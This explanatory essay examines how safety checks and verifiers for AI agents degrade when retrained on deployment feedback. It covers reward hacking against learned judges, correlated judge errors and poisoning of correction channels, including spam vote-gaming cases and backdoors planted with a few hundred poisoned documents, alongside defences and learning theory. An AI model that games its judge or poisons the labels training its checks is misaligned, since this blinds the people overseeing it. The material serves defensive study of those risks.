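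With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the scores of four judges, three of them frozen models from other families, didn't prevent the collapse, but showing the judge the true answer to 1% of the problems largely prevented it. A developer who had tested only the early stage would have concluded that the answers were unnecessary.

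### When labels from inside the loop are enough

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains why outside labels matter. If the verdicts are the only feedback on correctness, no monitoring program can tell which approved answers are wrong, even from a complete record of training that includes every output, every verdict and the model's internal probabilities. The same record could have arisen under different sets of correct answers, so more detailed logging of the same loop wouldn't help. In the branch example, if the check allows the deletion and nobody reports a problem, the log is the same whether or not someone needed the branches.

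Some methods nevertheless improve both the generator and the check without an answer key. In *CoVerRL* (2026), a model solves each problem several times and treats the most common answer as provisionally right. It also learns to filter out answers that are common but wrong, and both abilities improve together. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), updating the verifier along with the generator likewise gave better results on all five benchmarks than freezing the verifier.

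A model can improve on average even if nobody can identify its remaining mistakes, so these results are consistent with the limit on monitoring. Voting works when the right answer recurs across attempts and the wrong answers vary, as often happens in maths. It works less well when the model repeats one mistake. For example, an agent that misunderstands "clean up old branches" may select the shared branches on nearly every attempt, and a vote would then confirm the error.

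A more accurate fixed check also helps, but only partly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two checks, one that agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgements and one that agreed on 92%. The generator trained against the weaker check peaked at step 200, while the one trained against the stronger check kept improving until training ended. But even the stronger check still credited the generator with meeting some requirements that the panel judged unmet.

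Accurate labels don't prevent every failure of joint training. *$V_1$* (2026) trained a generator and a verifier together, using test results as the correct labels. The verifier learned to score every solution around 0.5, which was never far wrong. It stopped doing this when the reward required scores within 0.2 of the correct label. When the verifier trained on pairs of wrong solutions, the generator could also start producing only empty solutions, which were easy to judge. A coding agent could similarly make its check look more accurate by attempting only trivial commands.

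It may be safer to train the check and the generator in turn and keep the check's verdict out of the generator's reward. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, first trained a verifier to find, without a reference solution, the errors it could spot when shown one. They then froze the verifier and let the generator revise its answers using the verifier's comments. They rewarded the generator only if its final answer was right, so it gained nothing by misleading the verifier. On hard maths problems, the share the generator solved at the first attempt rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, whereas extending the usual training produced no gain.

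### From outside scorers to human overrides

A human override comes from outside the software but is only partly independent of it. The check and the agent both influence which cases the user sees, the agent may argue for its action, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Overrides are therefore less independent than an answer key but more independent than a judge's own verdicts.

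Overrides also cover far fewer cases than the outside scorers did. In OpenAI's snapshot, people had a decision to make in only three of 10,000 agent actions. Scoring one action in 16 would have meant examining 625, including actions that the check had approved. That rate suited an image generator and may be wrong for a coding agent, but overrides alone can't provide that kind of coverage.

Exploitation and staleness can affect a check even if it shares no weights with the generator. The kind of rewriting that Chen and Pan observed requires shared weights, because updating the generator can't directly alter a check that has its own.

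Retraining the generator and the check on the same overrides connects them less directly, because one wrong label can affect both. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, so the fall in probe AUC from 0.812 to 0.630 is not an estimate of the damage it would do. The damage could happen more slowly, because people supply far fewer labels than an automatic judge. It could also shift the check more consistently towards leniency.

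### When both parts make the same mistakes

A generator and a check that learn from the same labels may each stay as accurate as before and still become less safe as a pair. Suppose that 10% of an agent's commands are harmful and the check misjudges 10% of all commands. If the check's errors are independent of the agent's, it passes 10% of the harmful commands, or 1% of all commands. If its errors all fall on harmful commands, it passes every one of them, or 10% of all commands.

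In general, if the generator's error rate is $e_g$, the check's is $e_c$ and the correlation between their errors is $\phi$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = e_g e_c + \phi\sqrt{e_g(1-e_g)\,e_c(1-e_c)}$$

With both error rates at 10%, this simplifies to $0.01 + 0.09\phi$. A correlation of 0.39 would give 4.5%, or about 450 harmful commands passed in every 10,000, compared with 100 at zero correlation. At a correlation of 1, the check approves everything. The check is right 90% of the time in every case, so measuring its overall accuracy can't distinguish between them.

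A shared log can produce this correlation. If half of the generator's errors and half of the check's errors come from the same wrong overrides, and the rest are unrelated, the two fail together on about 5.3% of commands, although neither has become less accurate.

Separate models can have similar errors before any joint training. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this similarity after allowing for the agreement expected by chance. In its simplest form, the measure is

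$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often this would happen if their errors were independent. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match in 82% of cases by chance. If they actually match in 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full version also considers which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are.

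Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge answers from 39 models without access to the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller model from its own family right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time. The smaller model was less accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 41% against Llama's 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This similarity extended beyond model families, so buying the check from a different company may not be enough to avoid this bias.

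They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The models they tested are old, but research from 2026 has also found substantial dependence among judges on the same panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that such judges share training data, model families and later training methods.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how much this matters for a panel of nine. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide the same information:

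$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

All nine judges got the same 51 items wrong, 5.1% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

*JuryProbe* (2026) focuses on corrupted facts that several judges all miss. It treats some agreements to accept a claim as risky and checks those claims against evidence. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, added outside evidence to a panel judging code by replacing one judge's vote with a signal such as the result of running tests. Accuracy rose by 10.4 to 23.3 points on cases decided by a single vote. It didn't change on the others, because one vote could not reverse the majority.

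Replacing one vote would not correct any of the 51 cases in which all nine judges were wrong, because the panel would still be wrong by eight votes to one. The outside evidence can catch a mistake that every judge shares only if it can override the panel's vote.

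## Poisoning a check through the correction channel

If a developer retrains a check on corrections from deployment, anyone whose corrections are used helps train it, including people who want it to fail. They can poison the training data by deliberately adding misleading examples. Poisoning is more dangerous than an honest but careless override because the attacker chooses which cases to mislabel and can repeat the same false label thousands of times. Kim and colleagues designed LiSA to tolerate scattered random errors, but a method that does so may still fail against false labels that all bias the check in the same direction.

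A sound check can still block some of a poisoned generator's bad outputs, but a poisoned check passes bad outputs from any source. If the developer also uses the check's verdicts to choose training data, more bad data enters the next round of training.

*The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes an early version of Gmail's spam filter that was open to this problem. Gmail estimated each sender's reputation partly from users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam", and partly from the filter's own verdicts. Many users rarely clicked either button, so the engineers also needed training examples from mail that nobody had corrected. Suppose the filter passed 10,000 copies of a new spam message and recipients reported 500. If the engineers treated every unreported copy as legitimate, 95% of their labels for that message would be wrong. An attacker who got one batch past the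 filter would then gain thousands of false labels from recipients who did nothing. Taylor and colleagues used several rules of thumb to avoid this.

### False overrides and false miss reports

A false override loosens a check, while a false miss report makes it block legitimate work. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) describes both, drawing on Google's anti-abuse work, and calls the first "model skewing" and the second "feedback weaponization". In the branch deletion example, false overrides would train the check to allow bulk deletions. False miss reports could train it to block every command that uses a rival company's tool.

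People file false complaints to hurt competitors, take revenge or cover their tracks, according to Bursztein. In 2017 a group from the web forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app in the app stores. The attack targeted a ranking, but a check that retrains on complaints would be open to the same tactic. False reports that a check missed something can also end up loosening it. If they train the check to block too much, the developer may raise its threshold and users may switch it off.

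Attackers can make checks built on language models too strict or too lenient. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied a safety classifier that retrains on reported attacks. It found that outsiders could make the classifier block harmless requests or pass harmful ones by poisoning about 1% of the training data.

### Vote gaming in webmail

The best evidence of real attacks comes from webmail, where providers have long trained spam filters on users' votes and spammers earn money by getting through.

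In June 2010 Microsoft sued a group of people and companies over spam sent to users of Hotmail, its webmail service. *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010) alleges that they opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate. Microsoft (2010) explained in a blog post how this would work. The spammers first send a message to their own accounts, where the filter puts it in the junk folder. The hired workers open the folder and click "Not Spam". After enough clicks, the filter treats the message as clean, and the spammers send it to other users.

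The votes also gave the senders an excuse. Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that an associate of the main defendant said the messages were not spam, since many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox. A developer who looked only at the override log would also have concluded that the messages were not spam.

Opening accounts and paying workers is expensive, so some spammers used other people's accounts. In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied four months of voting data from a large webmail provider. Spammers were already using bots (automated programs) to send spam from accounts they had broken into. They had begun to use such accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam too, which Ramachandran and colleagues named a vote gaming attack. The votes caused the filter to mislabel spam as legitimate, so the spammers could keep sending from the same internet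 addresses for longer.

Ramachandran and colleagues report that existing detectors could not find these voters, so they modelled the attack and built a new detector. It uses clustering, which groups accounts that behave alike instead of judging each one separately. It flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. They describe it as nearly ten times as effective as the clustering methods then used to find compromised accounts that send spam.

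The 1.1 million figure measures the scale of the voting, not how much extra spam reached inboxes. The false positive rate is normally the share of honest accounts that a detector wrongly flags, so a provider with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly flag 170,000 of them. That may be acceptable if the provider only ignores their votes, but much less so if it closes the accounts.

Vote gaming was partly a response to better defences. *Mitigating spam using network-level features* (Ramachandran, 2011) lists it with checking blocklists for their own addresses and sending from hijacked address space as ways spammers got round systems that block senders with a bad reputation. The practice continued, and Google regularly saw advanced spammer groups report huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Bursztein counts at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early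 2018, but gives no figure for any spam that got through as a result.

### Whether honest users dilute bad labels

Developers of language models probably can't rely on honest users to outnumber attackers and cancel out the attackers' labels. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that ordinary users' feedback could change the claims a model outputs for everyone.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. The poisoned documents planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the trigger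 made the model produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data did not make them any more resistant.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that most resembles retraining on corrections. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests, but included some poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a request contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often the attack succeeded. The model behaved normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem.

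Logistic regression suggests why diluting false labels with honest ones can fail. An example changes a feature's weight only if it contains that feature, so if the false labels all involve a feature that honest examples never contain, adding honest data won't correct that feature's weight. Dilution should work better when attackers mislabel ordinary cases, because honest users label those too. If 1,000 people report a message as spam and 100 accounts vote that it is legitimate, a classifier that fits these votes gives it about a 91% chance of being spam.

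So honest users probably protect a check better against attempts to loosen it broadly than against a narrow exception that only the attacker knows about. But the figure of 250 doesn't transfer to votes, because Souly and colleagues assumed an attacker who could write the poisoned examples freely, while a voter can often only label something the system has already processed. They also tested only simple backdoors, and more complex behaviour might need more examples.

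In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) poisoned the preference data used to train 22 language models and found that the effect grew log-linearly with the poisoned share. This appears to conflict with the finding that the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples. But they altered part of an existing dataset, so a larger share also meant a larger number, and the result doesn't separate the two. Larger models were not reliably safer in their tests either.

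Adding clean data can even make poisoning more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which 600 poisoned examples were meant to give a model an unwanted persona. The persona appeared at most 8.3% of the time with up to 1,000 clean examples, but 72% to 77% of the time with 20,000. This happened only when the clean examples were of the same kind as the poisoned ones. With general instruction data, the persona almost never appeared. The result comes from two small models and an unusual sort of poison, so it doesn't establish a general rule, but it is a reason to test dilution before relying on it.

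### What a cap per account does

The simplest defence limits how many labels each account can contribute. If an attacker has $a$ accounts, each account may cast $c$ votes and honest users cast $h$ votes, the attacker's share of the labels is

$$s = \frac{ac}{ac + h}$$

*Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor, 2009) provides realistic values for $h$. In its sample from a large email provider, users sent about 1.5 million "this is spam" reports a day, but only 30,000 "this is not spam" reports. Suppose the 30,000 are all honest and come from 20,000 people, each sending at most ten. Suppose also that an attacker with 1,000 accounts sends 100 false "not spam" reports a day from each.

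| Daily cap per account | Attacker's accounts | False votes | Honest votes | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 25% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 5% |
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 1,100,000 | 1,100,000 | 20,000 | 98% |

The strictest cap cuts the attacker's share of the labels from 77% to 5%, and the attacker then needs 20 times as many accounts to supply half of them. The cap does little against an attacker with 1.1 million compromised accounts, the number that Ramachandran and colleagues flagged.

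An attacker needs fewer false votes to poison whichever correction honest users make less often. If the attacker cast the same 100,000 uncapped votes as false "spam" reports, the votes would make up only 6% of that day's total, because honest users report spam 50 times as often as they make the opposite correction. For a coding agent, the rarer correction is probably the miss report.

A cap also discards honest labels. In the example, the limit of one vote removes a third of them, all from the most active users. A looser cap discards fewer, since Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009), in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick*, observed that most email users supply very little data. Bursztein suggests instead giving each further report from the same account less weight. If the $n$th report counted for $1/n$, 100 reports from one account would count as about 5.2.

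Bursztein says that rate limits across the industry have been a major cause of the black market in accounts and internet addresses. Caps also restrict an attacker's share of the labels more than they restrict the total number of false labels. A thousand accounts voting once a day still supply 30,000 false labels in a month, which could be plenty to teach the check a narrow exception.

### Reputation and honest dissent

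A developer can instead give more weight to people whose earlier corrections proved right. In the system designed by Zheleva and colleagues, each user has a trust score $T$ between 0 and 1. It rises when the user is among the first to report something that the trusted group also identifies as spam, and falls when the user votes "not spam" on something the group has identified as spam:

$$T \leftarrow T + \alpha(1-T) \qquad\qquad T \leftarrow T - \beta T$$

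$\alpha$ sets how quickly users gain trust, and $\beta$ sets how quickly they lose it. A user's score can rise only once per period, such as a day, but it falls with every contrary vote. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, a new user needs at least 22 days of rewarded reports to reach a score of 0.9.

Zheleva and colleagues simulated an attack in which 15% of users were malicious but sometimes reported correctly to build trust, and measured who ended up in the trusted group.

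| Speed of gaining trust ($\alpha$) | Speed of losing trust ($\beta$) | Malicious share of trusted group | Honest users who became trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 14% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 78% |

The first setting barely works, since the trusted group is almost as contaminated as the whole population. Making trust slow to gain removes most of the attackers while excluding few honest users. Punishing mistakes harshly removes the last 2%, but it also excludes 21% of the honest users. Even the strictest setting let attackers in when they reported correctly more often. Compromised accounts could make this easier, because the attacker may inherit the owner's good record.

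Relying on reputation also reduces how much the system catches. In real data with no known attackers, a trusted group of 34,803 users, less than 1% of the provider's accounts, reported 43.8% of the spam campaigns that got past the existing filter. That figure assumes the system acts on a single trusted report. Waiting for several is safer but significantly reduced coverage.

The system does the most serious harm to users who correctly disagree with the majority. It has no independent label, so it treats agreement with trusted users as correctness. If the group wrongly identifies a newsletter as spam, the system lowers the trust score of every subscriber who objects. With $\beta$ at 0.9, one objection cuts a score of 0.9 to 0.09, and the subscriber needs another 21 days of rewarded reports to recover. An attacker who causes one wrong verdict can therefore also reduce the influence of the people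 most likely to correct it. Zheleva and colleagues suggest penalising objections only for a limited time after each verdict.

A coding check could face the same problem. Suppose hundreds of users override blocks on bulk branch deletions, and one user reports that such a deletion destroyed a colleague's work. That report may be the only accurate evidence of harm, but a trust score based on agreement with other users would rate that user as unreliable. Before lowering anyone's score, a developer could have experts review a sample of dissenting corrections. This is slow, but there are few cases to review when dissent is rare.

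### Accounts that vote together

Clustering can catch attackers who stay under every cap, because it looks for similarities between accounts. But honest people can also look coordinated. If a check wrongly blocks a company's internal tool, all the company's programmers may override the block in the same week. Discarding those overrides would remove the local knowledge that makes them useful.

A safer response is to keep correlated votes out of training until someone has reviewed them. For the internal tool, a reviewer could confirm that the commands are harmless and keep the labels, perhaps counting the group as one source instead of hundreds. This review takes staff time, and attackers can create more work by imitating many small groups.

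### Tracing, delaying and undoing corrections

Caps and clustering will miss some attackers, so developers also need a way to repair the damage. A provenance record lists the account that supplied each label, the time, the output being labeled and the version of the check that judged that output. If the developer later finds that someone broke into an account, they can remove every label it supplied. Fu and colleagues point out that developers usually lack a full history of their preference data.

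Without that history, they have to identify poisoned examples from the data alone. *TraceGuard* (2026) tests a filter that does this for multimodal data, which combines formats such as images and text. In one test, where a quarter of the examples were poisoned, the filter removed all the poisoned examples but also a third of the clean ones. It can also miss small sets of poisoned examples, which Souly and colleagues found were enough to create a backdoor.

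Tracking provenance creates a privacy risk, because the developer must store a link between people and their commands or messages for months. The record shows who supplied a label, but not whether the label was right or whether someone else was behind it. Bursztein warns against blaming whoever benefits from false votes, because attackers often promote innocent people's content to hide their own involvement.

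Delaying the use of corrections gives the developer time to spot compromised accounts before their labels reach the check. But Taylor and colleagues found that the source and content of a dedicated spam campaign could change hourly, and a filter that waits a week to learn from miss reports would be useless against it. Developers could act quickly on miss reports to limit harm, and hold overrides for longer to make the check harder to loosen. Users would then face false blocks for longer, and attackers could exploit the faster route by filing false miss reports.

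If poisoned labels get through, the developer can roll the check back to an earlier version. Training the poisoned version on more clean data is less disruptive but may not work. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), further clean training reduced the success rate of one poisoning attack only from 81% to 80%. In another test, a different kind of training reduced the success rate from 60% to 51%, but the model's score on a maths benchmark fell from 63.8% to 51.2%. Souly and colleagues, however, found that clean training slowly weakened one of their backdoors, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it.

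The developer has to notice the problem before rolling back. Bursztein recommends comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it correctly classifies a curated set of attacks and normal content. These tests should reveal a broad loosening of the check but could easily miss a backdoor, since neither the traffic nor the curated set is likely to contain its trigger.

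Rolling the check back to an earlier version also removes the honest corrections made since then and restores that version's errors. If the developer has records of where each label came from, they can retrain the earlier version on the labels that still look sound, so the loss is temporary. However, they need to know when the poisoning began, and some of the accounts may have been voting for months. If the generator trained on the poisoned check's verdicts during that time, the developer needs to roll the generator back too.

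## What online learning theory guarantees

Online learning theory studies algorithms that learn while in use. It can guarantee a limit on how many mistakes a check will ever make, even if an adversary chooses the commands. The guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and overrides don't meet all of them.

### A limit on mistakes

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) describes the standard protocol. In each round, the algorithm receives a case, predicts one of two labels, then receives the correct label and updates itself. For a check, the case is a command and the label is "block" or "allow".

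The simplest method is the halving algorithm. The check starts with a list of candidate rules, such as "block every deletion on a shared server", one of which is always right. It follows the majority of the rules that have agreed with every label so far. Whenever it makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong too, and it discards them. After $M$ mistakes, at most $N/2^M$ of the original $N$ rules remain. The correct rule always survives, so

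$$M \le \log_2 N$$

With 1,024 rules, the check makes at most ten mistakes, however many commands it judges. With a million rules, it makes at most 19. This limit doesn't restrict when the mistakes occur or how much harm they do, so one of the ten could be approving a command that deletes a production database.

If no rule is always right, theorists measure regret instead. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, define it as

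$$R_T = \max\left(\mathbb{E}\big[\text{algorithm's mistakes}\big] - \text{best single rule's mistakes}\right)$$

where the maximum is over all sequences of $T$ labelled cases. On a sequence where a check makes 130 mistakes and the best rule makes 100, the difference is 30. An algorithm learns successfully if its regret per case falls towards zero, which means that it eventually does about as well as the best rule. If the best rule is poor, so is the check.

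The ten-mistake limit holds only if every label is correct, every verdict gets a label, and one rule on the list is always right. If any of these conditions fails, the guarantee is weaker.

### When only a block reveals the label

*Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) studies an algorithm that gets feedback on only one of its two verdicts, like a person who learns whether an apple is good only by tasting it. A check that learns from overrides gets feedback only when it blocks a command, since users can't override a command that it allowed. A spam filter whose users never open the junk folder gets feedback only on the mail it lets through. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) reports that such feedback can severely impair standard algorithms that learn from their mistakes.

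Suppose an agent issues many kinds of command and exactly one kind is dangerous. If the check receives a label after every verdict, it can allow everything until it first allows a dangerous command, then block that kind, making only one mistake. If it receives labels only for the commands it blocks, a check that allows everything learns nothing and can keep allowing the dangerous kind indefinitely. To learn which kind is dangerous, it has to block some commands that it predicts are harmless.

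If the check blocks each command with probability $p$ as a test, it makes up to $pT$ false blocks over $T$ commands, and about $1/p$ misses before a test catches the dangerous kind of command. The total, $pT + 1/p$, is smallest when $p = 1/\sqrt{T}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{T}$. For 10,000 commands, this means testing 1% of them and making up to about 200 mistakes (2% of commands) instead of one. Over a million commands, the mistake rate would be up to about 0.2%, so the check still learns, but slowly.

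Long and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which Raman and colleagues restate. Take an algorithm that, with every label available, would make at most $M_+$ false blocks and $M_-$ misses. With labels only after blocks, a modified version makes at most

$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$$

mistakes on average. In the example, $M_+$ is 0 and $M_-$ is 1, which again gives 200.

If only one kind of command were harmless, the check could block everything until a user overrode a block on that kind, and it would make only one mistake. One-sided labels therefore make misses hard to correct, but not false blocks. Raman and colleagues proved that, when one rule in the set is always right, the best achievable number of mistakes stays constant, grows like $\sqrt{T}$ or grows in proportion to $T$, depending on the set.

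*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) showed that the algorithm doesn't have to choose its tests at random. Letting it decide which case to examine next can help more. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, compare this to a company choosing which job applicants to interview. They found that for some sets of rules, the algorithm can then keep its mistakes from growing faster than the logarithm of the number of cases. But by their criteria, in the problem with one dangerous kind of command, mistakes still grow roughly as the square root of the number of cases, even if the algorithm can choose the order.

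### When some labels are wrong

A single wrong label can make the halving algorithm discard the correct rule, and further errors can leave it with no rules at all. Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm avoids this by reducing a rule's influence gradually. Each rule starts with a weight of 1, and the check follows the side with the greater total weight. When the check makes a mistake, it halves the weight of every rule that was wrong. If the best rule disagrees with the labels $m$ times, the check disagrees with them at most

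$$2.41\,(\log_2 N + m)$$

times. This holds even if an attacker chooses the labels. With 1,024 rules and an $m$ of 20, the limit is 72.

However, the limit applies to disagreements with the labels, which may not be real mistakes. If 20 labels are wrong and one rule is always right, the check could make up to 92 real mistakes, by disagreeing with 72 correct labels and agreeing with the 20 wrong ones. That may be acceptable over 10,000 commands.

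Overrides are a harder case because their errors fall mostly on dangerous commands. In the earlier example of 1,000 blocks, reviewers overrode 86 of the 100 blocks on dangerous commands, which labeled those 86 commands "allow". A perfect rule would disagree with 86 of the 1,000 labels, while a rule that allows everything would disagree with only 14. Littlestone and Warmuth note that their limits also hold if the algorithm updates the weights in every round. In that version, the rule that allows everything ends up with $2^{72}$ times the weight of the perfect rule, so the check learns to approve dangerous commands even though the guarantee still holds.

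Labels that are both one-sided and unreliable slow learning further. Raman and colleagues proved that regret is then at most $3\sqrt{L\,T\log T}$, where $L$, the Littlestone dimension, measures how hard the set of rules is to learn. For 1,024 rules, $L$ is at most 10. If $L$ is 10, the upper limit is about 2,900 extra mistakes over 10,000 commands, or 29% of commands. Over a million commands, it falls to about 3.5%. Typical results may be much better, but no algorithm can guarantee fewer than about 112 extra mistakes over the first 10,000 commands.

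The theory is more encouraging about staleness. Littlestone and Warmuth also describe a version of their algorithm that stops reducing a rule's weight once the weight is very small, so the rule can regain influence if circumstances change. Each time a different rule becomes the best, the check makes a limited number of further mistakes, roughly proportional to $\log N$. Retraining can therefore keep up with occasional changes, provided the labels reflect them.

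### When the data react to the check

Regret compares a check with other rules on the same commands and labels. In practice, a different check would have led to different commands and labels, because the generator, users and attackers all respond to it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models that change the data they are trying to predict. If $\theta$ stands for a model's weights and $D(\theta)$ for the data that appear once the model is in use, repeated retraining means choosing

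$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

In words, each new model has the lowest average loss $\ell$ (its training penalty) on the data that the previous model produced. Whether this process settles depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, $\varepsilon$, limits how strongly the data react. If two models differ by a distance $d$, their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$.
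- Smoothness, $\beta$, limits how sharply training responds. When the data or the weights change by some amount, the gradient of the loss changes by at most $\beta$ times as much.
- Strong convexity, $\gamma$, is the minimum curvature of the loss. A positive $\gamma$ means that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

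$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Each round then multiplies the distance to that model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.

As an invented example, let $\theta$ be a check's leniency on an open-ended scale. Each retraining sets $\theta$ to the average leniency that users request through their corrections. Users would request 2 without the check's influence, but they get used to a lenient check, so they request $2 + \varepsilon\theta$. If the loss is half the squared difference between $\theta$ and the requested leniency, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, and retraining should converge if $\varepsilon$ is below 1.

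The check's leniency starts at 0. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it rises to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and approaches 4. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, it rises to 2, 4.4, 7.3 and 10.7, and keeps growing.

Retraining can also alternate endlessly between two predictions. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than 0.5, and 0 otherwise, so retraining produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Attackers could cause a similar cycle by hiding harmful commands in scripts whenever the check rates scripts as safe, and switching to another method once it rates them as dangerous. In *Strategic Apple Tasting*, Harris, Podimata and Wu study a related problem in lending and hiring, where applicants adjust their applications to get accepted and the decision-maker gets feedback only on those it accepts.

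Retraining can converge to a bad model. In the leniency example, the check settles at 4, twice what users would have asked for if it hadn't influenced them. Further retraining changes nothing, because the corrections now match what the check already does. The earlier toy model of drift also settles, with the check blocking about 5% of dangerous actions.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest loss on the data it produces. In their example, a model predicts a coin flip, and the coin's bias depends partly on the prediction. With a basic bias of 0.1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3, the stable prediction is 0.14 and the optimal one is 0.25. They also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the model's predictions affect the data only weakly. But an optimal model in this sense only predicts its own data well, and a leniency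 of 4 is still too lenient even though it is both stable and optimal.

Independent labels help with both problems. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, considered data in which a share $\alpha$ doesn't react to the model. The condition for convergence then becomes

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{(1-\alpha)\beta}$$

The table applies this to the leniency example, assuming that independent reviewers always ask for 2.

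| Share of independent labels | Final leniency if $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Final leniency if $\varepsilon = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | Grows without limit |
| 25% | 3.2 | 20.0 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 2.3 | 2.9 |

When the data react strongly, making 25% of the labels independent is enough to stop the runaway growth but leaves the check ten times too lenient. A developer who watched only for the check to settle would miss this error. Lee and Zrnic also found that retraining keeps up with outside changes only if those changes are gradual.

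These results don't guarantee that retraining will converge for a check built on a language model, because the loss of a large neural network isn't strongly convex in its weights. Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing, but it may still converge.

### When a model supplies some of its own labels

Corrections are scarce, so a developer may fill the gaps with the check's own verdicts. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when this stays under control. In each round of their model, the training set gains $m$ examples with human labels and $k$ with labels from the current model. If training never makes the model more biased than its data by more than $\delta$, the total bias added over any number of rounds is at most

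$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If each round uses 1,000 human labels and 4,000 model labels, a $\delta$ of one percentage point can grow to at most five points. The limit is two points if the numbers are equal, and there is no limit if no new human labels are added.

The size of $\delta$ depends on how the model handles uncertain cases. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. A model that always gives the likelier answer labels every new photograph "nurse", so the next training set has a larger share of nurses. A model that answers "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time keeps the original balance but gets more photographs wrong. Similarly, if 90% of a group of similar-looking commands are harmless, a check that always chooses the likelier label produces no "block" labels for that group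 in the new data.

The theory was tested on three tasks. In the first, a classifier was trained on images, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of images it called dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when 80% of the labels came from the model, and by 0.3 points when 50% did. Accuracy also improved because the training set was growing, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the added bias.

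The second task started with a large $\delta$. In categories of images where 70% of the people were labelled female, the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when 80% of the labels came from the model, and to 95% when 50% did. The formula gave no useful limit here, since a $\delta$ of 20 points allows the bias to grow by 100 points.

In the third task, a language model completed sentences, and Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model chose its words partly at random, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 quotation marks per completion over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the predicted limit. They think the limit failed because nothing guaranteed a small $\delta$ for that method.

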